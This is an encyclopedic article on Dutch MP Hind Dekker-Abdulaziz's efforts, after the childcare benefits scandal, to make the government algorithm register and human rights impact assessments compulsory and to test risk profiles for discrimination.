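# Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz and the oversight of Dutch government algorithms after the childcare benefits scandal

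## What went wrong in the childcare benefits scandal, and what had parliament already asked for?

Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz is a Dutch politician of Democrats 66 (D66), a liberal party. She sat in the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, from 25 January 2022 until the new House took office in December 2023. Before that she was a municipal councillor in Utrecht. At the 2021 election she was 28th on the D66 list, which won 24 seats, so she entered the House only when Hans Vijlbrief left to join Prime Minister Mark Rutte's fourth cabinet. In 2023 she was 46th on the list and D66 won nine seats, so she did not return. D66 was in government throughout her time in the House, and the state secretary (a junior minister) for digitalisation, Alexandra van Huffelen, whom she questioned about government algorithms, was also from D66.

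Those questions go back to the childcare benefits scandal (toeslagenaffaire), in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of people as fraudsters, partly through risk profiling. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the best-known study of the algorithm, calls it a "small but important" aspect of the affair, alongside harsh laws, ruthless recovery of money and officials who would not tell parents what they had done wrong. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the injustice was unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

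### The risk model

The Dutch state reimburses part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, from a third for high incomes up to 96 per cent for low ones. It pays in advance and settles the account afterwards, so a mistake in an application can become a debt a year later. To catch mistakes before paying, Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits office, used a "risk classification model" from April 2013 to November 2019. This algorithm ranked applications for childcare and rent benefits by how likely they were to contain an error.

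The model was an automated risk profile, a set of characteristics an authority uses to decide which people or applications get extra checks. Amnesty International (2026), in a study that also covers Danish and French systems, describes governments using such profiles to identify potential offenders before anyone has committed an offence. The Dutch model, however, predicted errors rather than fraud, and much of the damage came from an office that treated errors as fraud.

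Most of what is public about how the model worked comes from the Data Protection Authority's (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) July 2020 investigation report, *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, and a 2021 letter to the House from the Ministry of Finance (Ministerie van Financiën), *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*. Staff trained the model on thousands of applications that colleagues had checked by hand and found correct or incorrect. The training produced a scorecard with points for several dozen indicators, including income, the number of children, earlier benefit debts, whether the applicant had a partner and the distance between home and nursery. Each month, before payment, the software gave every draft decision a score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than nine in ten were below 0.2.

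Staff then checked the top of the list, though it is not quite clear how far down they went. The regulator mentions the 100 highest scores, but also cites a statement by Toeslagen that it in principle checked everything above 0.8 and then added the highest scores below that. According to the ministry, the number depended on how many staff were free.

An employee, never the model, decided whether someone was entitled to the benefit, but saw neither the score nor the reasons for it. New applicants got no money until the check was over, which could take months. The ministry writes that people who already received a benefit kept getting the old amount and only had to wait for a requested increase; Amnesty International describes the effect more broadly, as a suspension of payments. The strict way Toeslagen then applied the law mattered more. Until the end of 2019, a missing signature or a small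 unpaid part of the parent's own contribution was enough for it to stop the benefit and reclaim everything. Reviewers could label a parent a fraudster even for a minor error. Parents with that label who had to repay more than €3,000 were also marked, without any verification, for "deliberate intent or gross negligence", and so lost the right to repay in instalments.

The choice of training examples was another weakness. The first examples came mostly from applications that staff had already picked out for checking, and later ones included applications that the model had selected. If staff in 2013 looked harder at some groups than at others, the model would have reproduced that pattern from the start. Toeslagen added randomly chosen applications over the years, which should have weakened the effect. Still, the Ministerie van Financiën conceded in 2021 that it could not rule out bias, meaning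 results that are systematically skewed against a group. Such bias can arise even when origin is not an input.

### Nationality in the model

In this case origin was among the inputs, through an indicator that recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The ministry says it used the indicator because of a fraud case of the same period, in which a criminal group claimed benefits in the names of Bulgarians, and because, in the experience of staff, applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. On the scorecard of May 2018, one value of the indicator added 8 points and the other subtracted 1. The director of Toeslagen told the regulator that not being Dutch raised the risk, so the 8 points must have gone to applicants without Dutch nationality. According to the scorecard, applicants whose nationality was missing or unknown also received the 8 points. The indicator could not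 put anyone at the top of the list by itself.

A deputy ombudsman questioned the indicator as early as 2013. After an explanation from Toeslagen, he replied that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect. The indicator stayed in the childcare model until October 2018, when it was removed because retraining had shown that it no longer helped to predict errors, not because of concerns about discrimination. The tax authority dated the indicator's use to 2013, but the regulator could document it only from March 2016 because no records of earlier training existed.

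Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found three violations of privacy law. Toeslagen had kept data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants, which it did not need. It had used nationality for the indicator, although a less intrusive method was available. It had also used nationality to look for organised fraud. An order of July 2013, for instance, required a monthly query on the nationality of all applicants to reveal any sudden rise in one group. The regulator also judged the indicator and the fraud searches discriminatory, because they distinguished by nationality without an objective justification. The model never used second nationality and counted a Dutch citizen with another passport simply as Dutch, though accounts of the scandal often confuse the first two violations.

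The regulator was slow to establish the facts, through no fault of its own. In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it held no data on second nationalities and did not select by nationality. In April 2019 the director of Toeslagen admitted that this had been partly wrong and partly incomplete. In its decision of 25 November 2021, the regulator fined the Minister of Finance, who was legally responsible for the data, €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021).

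Amnesty went further than the regulator and called the use of the indicator racial profiling. This is debatable, because the indicator put a Swede in the same category as a Syrian and missed every Dutch citizen of foreign descent. Amnesty argues that scoring people by nationality in a search for fraud assumes a link between ethnicity and crime. A later discovery gives Amnesty's view some support. The state secretary for finance told the House about another indicator in April 2022, in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022). This indicator was the age of a person's citizen service number, and according to the tax authority's own documentation, it was used to find out how long someone had been in the Netherlands. An immigrant who had since become Dutch would presumably still have stood out on it.

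Amnesty also objected that the model was a black box even to the staff who worked with it, and that nobody had assessed its effect on human rights beforehand. It called for independent human rights oversight and a legal ban on using nationality, ethnicity or their proxies (neutral-looking data, such as a postcode, that correlate with them) in risk scoring. It also wanted a public register of government algorithms and a binding human rights assessment, both of which Dekker-Abdulaziz later pursued.

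### How many people

By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, though Amnesty noted that the exact number was unknown. That figure covers the benefits system as a whole, not just the model. The Ministerie van Financiën separately counted about 79,000 people whom staff checked by hand between 2014 and 2019 after the model had selected them, for rent and childcare benefit together. Being checked did not in itself mean being harmed, so the two figures should not be added or compared.

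Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among the 79,000, partly because the benefits are highest for the poor. The ministry also had to send a letter correcting what it had told the House four months earlier. The risk scores had been used beyond the monthly checks, in fraud investigations within Toeslagen and even in work on terrorist financing, and the ministry could not rule out that people had suffered disproportionately as a result. Dekker-Abdulaziz had been in the House for three months when the letter arrived.

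### What the House had asked for before 2022

By then the House had been asking about algorithms for almost four years, mostly through motions. A motion is a short text in which the House asks the cabinet to do something or states an opinion. Motions carry political weight but are not legally binding. A minister who ignores one risks, at worst, losing the confidence of the House.

Much of the bargaining over motions takes place before any vote. The Tweede Kamer's *Big data en de bescherming van persoonsgegevens* records a debate in early June 2018 in which Kees Verhoeven, who handled the subject for D66 before Dekker-Abdulaziz, proposed a motion on algorithms with a considerable impact on citizens. It asked the government to aim to publish their workings and source code, and to audit those that had to stay secret. The Minister for Legal Protection objected that tax evaders could exploit published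 formulas and that the work would be enormous. He offered a letter later that year if Verhoeven would hold the motion back, and Verhoeven agreed. The minister said he would have to advise against a second motion, about the fraud detection system SyRI, if it came to a vote. He took over three motions by other members, which then needed no vote.

A year later Verhoeven tried again with Harry van der Molen of the Christian Democrats (CDA). He told the IT magazine Computable that the use of algorithms in government was growing uncontrolled and that nobody kept a central record of them. He wanted a supervisor who could sometimes say "no, the chance of discrimination is too great here". On 29 May 2019, *Motie van de leden Verhoeven en Van der Molen* (Verhoeven and Van der Molen, 2019) asked for a plan for such supervision and for a guideline, including an impact analysis, on algorithms with possibly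 far-reaching consequences for civil rights. This description of the algorithms is an early form of what debates in Dekker-Abdulaziz's time called a high-risk algorithm, meaning one whose use can seriously affect people's rights, health or safety, although exactly which algorithms qualified remained in dispute.

The House adopted the motion on 18 June 2019. The coalition was divided, with D66 and the CDA voting in favour and Rutte's own party, the VVD, voting against (Tweede Kamer, *Stemming motie Digitale Overheid*, 2019). In September, a second *Motie van de leden Verhoeven en Van der Molen* (2019) proposed adding a duty to report far-reaching algorithms, because the government itself did not have a clear picture of which ones its agencies were using.

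Parliament's demands became much blunter after the scandal brought down the cabinet. In the debate of 19 January 2021, four days after the resignation, Klaver, Azarkan and colleagues (2021), in *Motie van het lid Klaver c.s*, asked the government to exclude nationality, ethnicity and place of birth completely from every risk model, risk profile and blacklist, and to set up an algorithm register so that anyone could keep watch. Rob Jetten of D66 also signed the motion. The signatories argued that deleting nationality is not enough, since a postcode or even an IP address can be used to build a discriminatory profile, yet their remedy was to delete three variables. Such a list misses indicators like the age of the citizen service number, which came to light fifteen months later.

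On the same day, Marijnissen, Ploumen and colleagues asked the government in *Motie van het lid Marijnissen c.s* (2021) to inform the people on the tax authority's blacklist, and to propose by 1 March how it would clean up tainted data, risk models and the use of nationality in all its institutions. The House adopted both motions (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van de rapporteurs*, 2023), which together led to the ministries' clean-up operation.

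They also show how little a motion can force the cabinet to do. On 26 February 2021 Knops (2021), then state secretary for the interior, told the House that he would miss the deadline because he still had to consult other ministries. The cabinet also declined to abolish risk models in advance and chose to test whether each use of data on origin was lawful, which fell well short of complete exclusion.

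More motions followed that spring. On 15 April Salima Belhaj of D66 proposed that public bodies stop using ethnicity to fight fraud, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Discriminatie* (2021). Two weeks later, in a debate on newly released secret cabinet minutes about the scandal, the House backed *Motie van de leden Klaver en Ploumen* (Klaver and Ploumen, 2021) and so declared that racism must end as soon as possible, in any case by stopping the use of discriminatory algorithms. Computable reported that only three parties, PVV, FvD and JA21, voted against. The wide majority is less impressive because the sentence on algorithms is one of many, on subjects from legal aid to subsidies, and all of them express views without requesting anything of the government.

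Parliament returned to supervision in July, when Snels and Kat (2021), in *Motie van de leden Snels en Kat*, asked the cabinet to find out whether the Data Protection Authority had the capacity to supervise algorithms. Kat was another D66 member. On 28 October 2021, two days after Amnesty published its report, Dassen, Leijten and colleagues (2021), in *Motie van het lid Dassen c.s*, asked the government to oblige public bodies to use the register it had announced but not made mandatory. All seven signatories belonged to the opposition, and none was from D66.

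## Did she get the algorithm register and the human rights test made compulsory?

Dekker-Abdulaziz did not get them made compulsory by law. The House adopted two of her motions for a compulsory human rights test, and the second also covered the algorithm register, but the cabinet responded with guidance, target dates and progress reports. In September 2025 it declined to make registration a legal duty. The register has still grown, from 109 entries at its launch to 1,450 in June 2026.

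### The register and the test

The algorithm register (Algoritmeregister) is a public website where Dutch public bodies describe the algorithms they use. For each algorithm, they state what it does, its category, which assessments they have carried out and whether it is in use. One entry, for example, describes a decision tree that helps the health care inspectorate decide which new care providers to look at first. The inspectorate classes it as an "impactful" algorithm and lists a privacy assessment, but not the human rights test.

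That test (Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes, IAMA) is a questionnaire for judging an algorithm's effect on human rights before an organisation starts using it. The Utrecht Data School and Professor Janneke Gerards developed it, according to Utrecht University's *Lower House approves mandatory use of Human Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment* (2022), and the Ministry of the Interior commissioned it. It begins with whether the policy needs an algorithm at all, then covers the steps of building and using one and the human rights at stake in each. Van Huffelen told the House that she found the opening question extremely important, because an algorithm may not be the best tool.

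### The first motion

Dekker-Abdulaziz had been in the House for two months when she proposed making the human rights test compulsory. On 29 March 2022 she and Kauthar Bouchallikh of GroenLinks, a green opposition party, asked the government in a motion to require the test before anyone uses an algorithm to evaluate people or make decisions about them (*Motie van de leden Bouchallikh en Dekker-Abdulaziz*, 2022). They also wanted a duty to publish the results where possible. The motion was not limited to central government or to high-risk algorithms.

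The House adopted the motion on 5 April. All four coalition parties voted in favour, and only the SGP, JA21, PVV and FVD voted against, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Digitale overheid, datagebruik en algoritmen, digitale identiteit* (2022). ECNL's *Netherlands sets precedent for human rights safeguards in use of AI* (2022), a reaction from a civil society group, announced that parliament had agreed to make human rights assessments mandatory, but the cabinet still had to turn the request into a rule.

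The cabinet did not make the test compulsory. The interior ministry reported on the motion in a letter of 7 October 2022, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022). The cabinet told the Tweede Kamer that it would combine the existing duties and guidelines in an "implementation framework", which would advise public bodies to take the necessary safeguards. The ministry also planned to ask about 20 public bodies to try the test on risky algorithms, and offered expertise and money to those that could not manage it alone. This was sensible as a pilot, but public bodies could still choose not to take the test.

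### Asking for a deadline

Van Huffelen presented a first version of the register on 21 December 2022, in another *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022). Participation was voluntary, although the House had asked for it to be compulsory in the Dassen motion a year earlier. The register had 109 entries at its launch and the same number at the debate of 15 February 2023. Bouchallikh pointed out that fewer than 30 of them came from central government, where the Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), its independent auditor, had found at least 86 algorithms.

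In that debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023), Dekker-Abdulaziz called it disappointing that so few parts of government took part voluntarily. She wanted the duty to apply only to central government, because a register that covered too much would become an unmanageable heap of data.

Van Huffelen promised to press her fellow ministers to fill the register. Dekker-Abdulaziz replied that D66 would rather oblige them to, and asked whether registration could become compulsory before the EU's AI Act required it, or at least at the same time. The AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, was still under negotiation. Van Huffelen agreed that the register had to become compulsory, but said that legislation takes time. Dekker-Abdulaziz then asked whether she had a deadline for her colleagues, for example with one step due by 1 May and another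 by 1 January, since otherwise the state secretary would be left waiting. Van Huffelen answered that the register should be full by the end of the year, as far as central government was concerned. This delighted Rahimi of the VVD, who had thought the deadline was the end of 2024.

 

Volt's Marieke Koekkoek suggested creating the duty quickly by putting a short framework clause in law first and setting the details later by decree. Van Huffelen did not take this up, but promised to tell the House before the summer whether registration could become compulsory ahead of the AI Act.

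Bouchallikh also said that nobody had carried out a single human rights test. Van Huffelen replied, without giving a number, that the tax authority, the fine collection agency and several municipalities and provinces had already done so, and that the register was merely behind.

### D66 votes against a duty, then proposes one

Six weeks later Stephan van Baarle of DENK and Barbara Kathmann of the Labour Party (PvdA) proposed requiring public bodies to register all their high-risk algorithms. The House rejected their motion on 4 April 2023, and D66 voted against it, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2023). D66's support would have given the motion a narrow majority, based on the seats the parties then held. The party may have objected to the motion's scope, which extended beyond central government. However, it helped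 pass a motion the same day by Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party (SP) to end the register's blanket exception for law enforcement.

D66 also voted against a motion, again by Van Baarle and Kathmann, that asked for a definition of "high-risk algorithm" and an overview of where the government used them. In February Van Baarle had pressed Van Huffelen for that definition three times. In reply she referred to the draft AI Act and to systems that use personal data and may endanger fundamental rights, health or safety. An algorithm that helps decide on a benefit would count, but one that controls a lift would not. She could not say how many high-risk algorithms the government had.

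Dekker-Abdulaziz nevertheless built her own motion on the term. On 13 June 2023 Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023), in *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz*, argued that citizens had too few ways to check whether algorithms obeyed the law and respected human rights, and that the government hardly used the two instruments it had developed for this purpose. She made two requests:

- From now on, central government must enter every new high-risk algorithm in the register and subject it to the human rights test.
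- Every ministry must report to the House each year on its progress in registering existing and new algorithms.

This was much less than she had asked for in 2022. The test would not apply to algorithms already in use or to municipalities, and the duty to publish the results had been dropped. But in a debate two days later, also published as a *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023), she said that State Secretary Van Huffelen regarded the motion as a good step, because the AI Act would later impose such duties on the whole of government anyway.

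The House adopted the motion on 20 June. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Jaarverslagen en slotwetten BZK, EZK en JenV 2022 inzake digitalisering* (2023) lists fifteen parties and groups in favour, including the SP, the VVD and the SGP, and four against: JA21, the PVV, FVD and Groep Van Haga.

The record gives no reasons for their opposition, and none of the four took part in the debates of 15 February or 15 June. JA21 and FVD had supported the wider registration duty in April but opposed the human rights test in 2022, so the test was probably their reason for opposing. The PVV had opposed both measures, but Groep Van Haga had supported both, so its vote in June is hard to explain.

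### What a register leaves open

Criticism also came from members who wanted stricter control. Leijten complained in February that nobody had settled what belonged in the register, by when, and what would happen to a public body that ignored it. Her main objection was that the House was discussing registers and supervisors while the government kept using algorithms without having decided what they may be used for. She mentioned an Amsterdam system for predicting which children would turn to crime. Van Huffelen answered that the city no longer used it, and that the human rights test started with the question Leijten was asking. Leijten replied that the state secretary always referred to agendas and work programmes when asked what was happening now.

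Her objection applies more to the register than to the test. A public body can accurately describe a bad algorithm in the register and keep using it. With the test, officials at least have to consider whether the algorithm is needed, but that helps only if they do so before committing to the system and if someone can act on a negative answer.

Kathmann doubted that registers or tests could replace a thorough inspection of an algorithm. Following Joris Krijger, a doctoral researcher in Rotterdam, she proposed expert teams with full access, in confidence where necessary. Van Huffelen conceded that knowing an algorithm exists is not enough to understand what it does, but she did not want another committee. She expected researchers and interest groups to study the register entries, and said the supervisor could already inspect algorithms that had to stay secret. In April the House adopted Kathmann's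 motion to investigate the idea of expert teams, this time with D66 in favour.

Bouchallikh reported a warning from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) that registration is no substitute for continuous checks and that citizens might not find the information useful. Van Huffelen agreed that organisations must keep watching whether an algorithm develops a bias during use. She also largely conceded the second point, saying that the register was mainly for researchers and interest groups and that ordinary citizens should learn in other ways how the government reaches its decisions. This weakens the case in Dekker-Abdulaziz's motion, which rested on what citizens could check for themselves, though a journalist or a lawyer can still check on their behalf if the algorithm is in the register.

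### From a duty to a target date

In June 2023 the register had 123 entries, only 14 more than in February. Two days after the House adopted Dekker-Abdulaziz's motion, she and Farid Azarkan of DENK submitted written questions about a report on the register by the broadcaster NOS. Van Huffelen replied on 5 July that the register was part of a wider package of measures (Dekker-Abdulaziz, Azarkan and Van Huffelen, 2023, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*).

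On 7 July the cabinet set its policy and published the implementation framework, which appears among the annexes in the Eerste Kamer's *Verzamelbrief 'algoritmen reguleren'* (2023). Each ministry would register at least its high-risk algorithms by the end of 2025, according to an internal note of the education ministry, *Ondertekening TK-brief over voortgang Algoritmeregister bij OCW*. This was two years later than the deadline Dekker-Abdulaziz had obtained in February.

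She had more success with her second request. Since May 2024 the cabinet has reported every year on how far central government has filled the register, but in a single report on government operations rather than in separate ones from each ministry.

Municipalities supplied many of the register's early entries. Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* (2024) counted 291 entries in mid-February 2024, of which Amsterdam, Utrecht, The Hague and Rotterdam had supplied 118. Most municipalities had published nothing. By 1 January 2025 the register had 675 entries.

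The House was still dissatisfied. On 20 February 2025, Six Dijkstra noted in a motion that the register was only very partly filled, with ten months to go (*Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra*, 2025). He asked every ministry for a plan covering both high-risk AI systems (category A in the register's guidelines) and "impactful algorithms" (category B), which include those that select people for checks. Only the CDA voted against the motion (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*, 2025). The PVV, JA21 and FVD had opposed Dekker-Abdulaziz's motion but supported this one, which did not mention the human rights test.

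In May, Van Nispen (2025) went further in *Motie van het lid Van Nispen*, stating that the government had not carried out the House's request to publish its algorithms and automated selection tools. He asked the government to publish every algorithm that might involve risk profiling. He argued that without clear documentation, nobody can establish whether a human plays a meaningful part in a decision.

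The ministries' plans show that a duty limited to high-risk algorithms would require nothing of the tax authority if "high-risk" means category A. The tax authority reported no algorithms in category A and 84 in category B, according to the Ministerie van Financiën. It had dealt with 39 of the 84, resulting in 35 published entries. Toeslagen, where the scandal had begun, was not due to finish registering until 2026.

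Other ministries set modest targets. The infrastructure ministry (IenW) told its organisations to publish at least one impactful algorithm in 2025 and the rest no later than 2026. The agriculture ministry (LVVN) set the same minimum and aimed for an up-to-date register by March 2026.

### The refusal of a legal duty

In January 2025 the House had also asked the cabinet to explore a legal duty to register. State secretary Eddie van Marum replied on 9 September 2025 that such a duty was "not (yet)" opportune (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). He said Dekker-Abdulaziz's motion was one of the motions that had led ministries to promise to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of the year. Instead of a law, he proposed turning the implementation framework into a standard that auditors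 can check, so that public bodies would have to account for their algorithms to elected councils and supervisors. He also asked the government's internal auditors to examine whether the register was accurate and complete.

An audit of completeness is an improvement, because a count of entries cannot show what is missing. But it gives no one the power to make a reluctant organisation register its algorithms. The letter also gives no figure for completed human rights tests, so it does not show whether that half of the motion has had much effect.

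The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) lists 1,450 entries from all levels of government as of 5 June 2026, the latest count available. The total grew fastest in December 2025, the month of the cabinet's deadline, when it rose by 81. In the following months it rose by 20 to 34 a month. This suggests that a deadline helps even without a legal duty. But more than half of the entries, 757, are in the category "other algorithms", while 653 are impactful algorithms and 41 are high-risk AI systems.

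### Waiting for other laws

Van Huffelen had pointed to two laws that would partly serve the same purpose. The first was a bill to amend the General Administrative Law Act (Algemene wet bestuursrecht), which governs how public bodies take decisions. The bill was meant to show people when an authority had used an algorithm in a decision, which data it had used and where those data came from. Anyone who wanted to object would then know what to object to. This would help individuals more directly than a register, but it would not make the human rights test compulsory.

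Dekker-Abdulaziz asked in February 2023 when the House would receive the bill. The committee chair was about to record a promise that it would come soon, but struck the promise from the list when Van Huffelen said it was not her bill. In September 2025 Van Marum was still saying that he would write to the House about algorithmic decision-making later. A separate draft on the government's consultation site, Internetconsultatie.nl, would prescribe a standard method for testing whether an algorithm discriminates, but it too creates no duty while it remains a draft. As of late 2026, the cabinet does not appear to have introduced a general duty to register algorithms.

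The second law was the AI Act, which Van Huffelen expected in 2023 to require a prior assessment of high-risk systems. She said that the Netherlands could choose its own human rights test for this. Leijten and Van Baarle objected to waiting for the EU, and Kathmann warned that the draft left out the assessment in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The cabinet can hardly be blamed for not foreseeing this in 2023. But Dekker-Abdulaziz had asked for a Dutch duty to cover the time before the European one, and that period will now last at least four years and five months from the adoption of her motion. Until the European duties apply, registration and the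 human rights test depend largely on the ministries' promises. The tax authority has no algorithms in category A, so even the European deadline may change little there.

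## How did she want the government to find discrimination in its risk profiles?

Dekker-Abdulaziz wanted researchers to use statistical analysis to test a few government algorithms for bias each year, and every ministry to keep reporting on its data and algorithms. The cabinet preferred to search for discrimination once. Van Huffelen promised bias studies in June 2023, but it is unclear whether any took place.

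### The clean-up operation

The one-off search was the clean-up operation that followed from the Marijnissen and Klaver motions. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties set out the approach in a letter of 8 April 2021. Each ministry would list where it used data related to people's origin, then test whether each use was lawful and proper. A use was unlawful if no law allowed it, and improper if a law allowed it but nothing objectively justified it. The ministry would end any use that failed the test, clean up the data and, where necessary, inform the people concerned.

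The interior ministry coordinated the operation, but every ministry searched its own organisation and reported separately to the Tweede Kamer. The justice ministry's investigation alone involved 61 organisations, according to its report.

On 19 October 2022 the House's committee on digital affairs appointed Dekker-Abdulaziz and Renske Leijten of the SP as rapporteurs, members who follow a subject on the committee's behalf. They commented on the ministries' reports as these came in, but did not examine the algorithms themselves. The House published their overall report on 10 May 2023.

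The rapporteurs doubted that the ministries had all looked for the same thing. All eight ministries in their table had searched for nationality and ethnicity, but only three had searched for race. Only five had searched for place of birth, which the Klaver motion explicitly mentioned, though the others had at least looked at country of birth. Some ministries had also examined fewer organisations than planned. The infrastructure ministry, for instance, was supposed to look at 25 additional public bodies, but its report did not mention them.

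The test for improper use was even vaguer. The education ministry had asked whether a use was "socially acceptable", without explaining how it decided that. There was a central test framework, but it consisted of existing laws.

### The debate of 15 June 2023

The committee postponed its debate on the results, planned for May, because the reports of the foreign and defence ministries were missing. At the debate on 15 June, Dekker-Abdulaziz called the result meagre and compared it to a *bespreekgeval*, a pupil whose teachers have to discuss whether he can move up a year. She objected to the two late reports, the exclusion of images and the absence of the police, according to the Tweede Kamer.

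She was wrong about the police. Van Huffelen pointed out that the justice ministry's report, which the House had received in July 2022, included them. Van Baarle of DENK, who had made the same complaint, apologised. The rapporteurs' own report notes that the police and the probation service had looked for data on ideology. The intelligence service AIVD was indeed missing, which Van Huffelen defended by saying that the service had its own supervisory committee.

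The objection about images was stronger. The ministries of economic affairs and agriculture had left out camera surveillance, photos of events and bodycam footage because they did not expect anyone to use them to distinguish people by origin. Van Huffelen said that some ministries had looked at images, but not whether the others should have.

She told the committee that three ministries still had work to do:

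- The interior ministry was still investigating its use of personal data in hiring external staff. It also had to change a register of passport alerts, where its use of origin was disproportionate.
- The foreign ministry had to answer questions from the Data Protection Authority about a risk model for visas.
- At the defence ministry, the military police (Koninklijke Marechaussee) used nationality or place of birth in risk profiles. The ministry had judged this lawful and proper.

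As far as the ministries knew, nobody had suffered any consequences, so they had not informed anyone.

Van Baarle called the operation chaos. He asked what it was worth if every ministry used its own definitions and nobody had defined a risk model. Van Huffelen answered that all ministries had examined nationality, ethnicity and place of birth, and had added other characteristics where these played a role in their work. Her claim about the three shared characteristics does not match the rapporteurs' table. Adding others only where relevant is reasonable for a ministry that holds little personal data, but it assumes that ministries knew what data they held before they started looking.

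Dekker-Abdulaziz agreed that the coordination had not gone very well so far, but she did not put all the blame on her party colleague Van Huffelen. She said the House had not asked for central coordination in its motion, and that there had been no state secretary for digitalisation at the time. She asked Van Baarle whether he agreed that every ministry was responsible for keeping its algorithms free of discrimination. He did, but replied that Van Huffelen had claimed the coordinating role and ignored the House's warnings.

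### The visa algorithm

Her main example was the foreign ministry's risk model for short-stay Schengen visas. Officials used it when assessing applications, under a procedure called "information-supported decision-making". Dekker-Abdulaziz said the model was partly based on origin and that the ministry had kept using it despite objections from its own officials. She called it a textbook example of a discriminatory algorithm.

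D66 had asked written questions about the model, and the reply included the conclusions of PMP, a consultancy that had examined it. She read out two of them. PMP considered the visa process proper under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, provided that the algorithm was not biased, but it could not establish whether the algorithm was biased without a statistical validation study.

Dekker-Abdulaziz asked whether the ministry had carried out such a study and, if so, whether the House could see it. Van Huffelen did not know. She first offered to discuss it with the foreign minister, and later said he would investigate it himself and talk to the Data Protection Authority. She said she would ask his ministry to report to the House.

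The regulator's formal investigation was still open in November 2024, according to *Rode draden rapportage uitvoering Motie#21* (2024), a review of the clean-up by the government's internal auditors, Auditdienst Rijk. The auditors add that the regulator's discussions with the foreign ministry had begun earlier and separately from the clean-up. At the time of the clean-up, the ministry had no data protection officer, and its chief privacy officer was not involved. It is unclear whether anyone did the validation study or how the investigation ended.

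### Why removing origin data is not enough

The visa model used origin openly, but Dekker-Abdulaziz was also worried about models that do not. She said that whenever she asked about bias, she was told that the algorithm contained no variables related to origin, so she could sleep soundly. But an algorithm that finds fraud in a certain district learns to keep looking there, and the clean-up would not reveal this.

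Suppose, for example, that two districts are equally large and that 2 per cent of the residents of each commit fraud. An authority checks 400 people in the first district and finds 8 cases, and checks 100 in the second and finds 2. It then divides next year's 500 checks in proportion to the cases it found in each district. The first district had 80 per cent of the cases, so it gets 400 checks again. Chance may shift the split slightly each year, but nothing in this method restores equal shares. Each year the authority checks about 392 honest people in the first district and 98 in the second. If many people in the first district are of foreign descent, the checks fall mainly on them, although the authority has never recorded anyone's origin.

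In this simple case, an official could discover the mistake by dividing cases by checks, which gives 2 per cent in both districts. In practice this is harder, because staff do not pick people at random within a district either. A random sample solves that problem, but it must be large enough to show that the rates are equal. With 250 checks in each district, the authority would expect 5 cases in both, but could easily find 3 in one and 7 in the other.

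Dekker-Abdulaziz also said that searching in one place strengthens the bias. In the example the bias only persists, but it would grow if the authority moved all its checks to the district with the most cases. The authority would then find no cases in the other district and take this as confirmation. The tax authority's model had a related weakness in its training examples.

Nobody in the debate pointed out that deleting all data on origin makes it harder for a government to test whether a model selects people of foreign descent more often. To run such a test, researchers need to know, or at least estimate, who those people are.

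### What the cabinet promised

Dekker-Abdulaziz asked Van Huffelen to have a bias study done "now and then". Van Huffelen thought it went too far to suggest that officials did not think about bias, and mentioned the human rights test and a guideline on non-discrimination. But she promised to have such studies done, and added that officials should look for bias both before and during an algorithm's use.

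Rahimi of the VVD asked how often "now and then" was and whether the studies were technically feasible. Dekker-Abdulaziz replied that she meant a few algorithms a year and that a scientific method already existed. In her closing answer, Van Huffelen said only that the government would look at bias checks as part of its implementation framework and was still working out how to do them. The committee chair then read out the promises made in the debate, which did not include the bias studies.

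Dekker-Abdulaziz also asked for each ministry's annual report to include a section on tainted data and algorithms, an idea Van Baarle supported. Van Huffelen refused, saying that annual reports were about the budget and that the government did not intend to repeat the clean-up every year. She preferred to deal with reporting in a future information act, which a government commissioner was working on. Earlier in the same debate, however, she had said that ministries should of course report every year on their use of algorithms.

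Dekker-Abdulaziz did not find this concrete enough. She asked why the ministries could not repeat in their annual reports what they had just done. She said ministries would start using new algorithms in the coming year and asked how the House would find out whether these contained discriminatory variables. Van Huffelen referred her to the implementation framework and could not say when the information act would arrive.

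### What the auditors concluded

The auditors' review came from a motion by Van Baarle that the House had rejected but Van Huffelen carried out anyway. Van Baarle doubted from the start that the auditors were the right choice. In February 2023 he reminded the House that they had supervised the tax authority for years without noticing anything like the benefits scandal. The rapporteurs still recommended the auditors, and the committee agreed.

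Van Baarle's second objection was that the assignment ruled out any judgement on whether the ministries' results were accurate or complete. Van Huffelen promised to look at the assignment again. On 12 July 2023 the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties told the House that it had changed the wording but that the investigation would stay the same.

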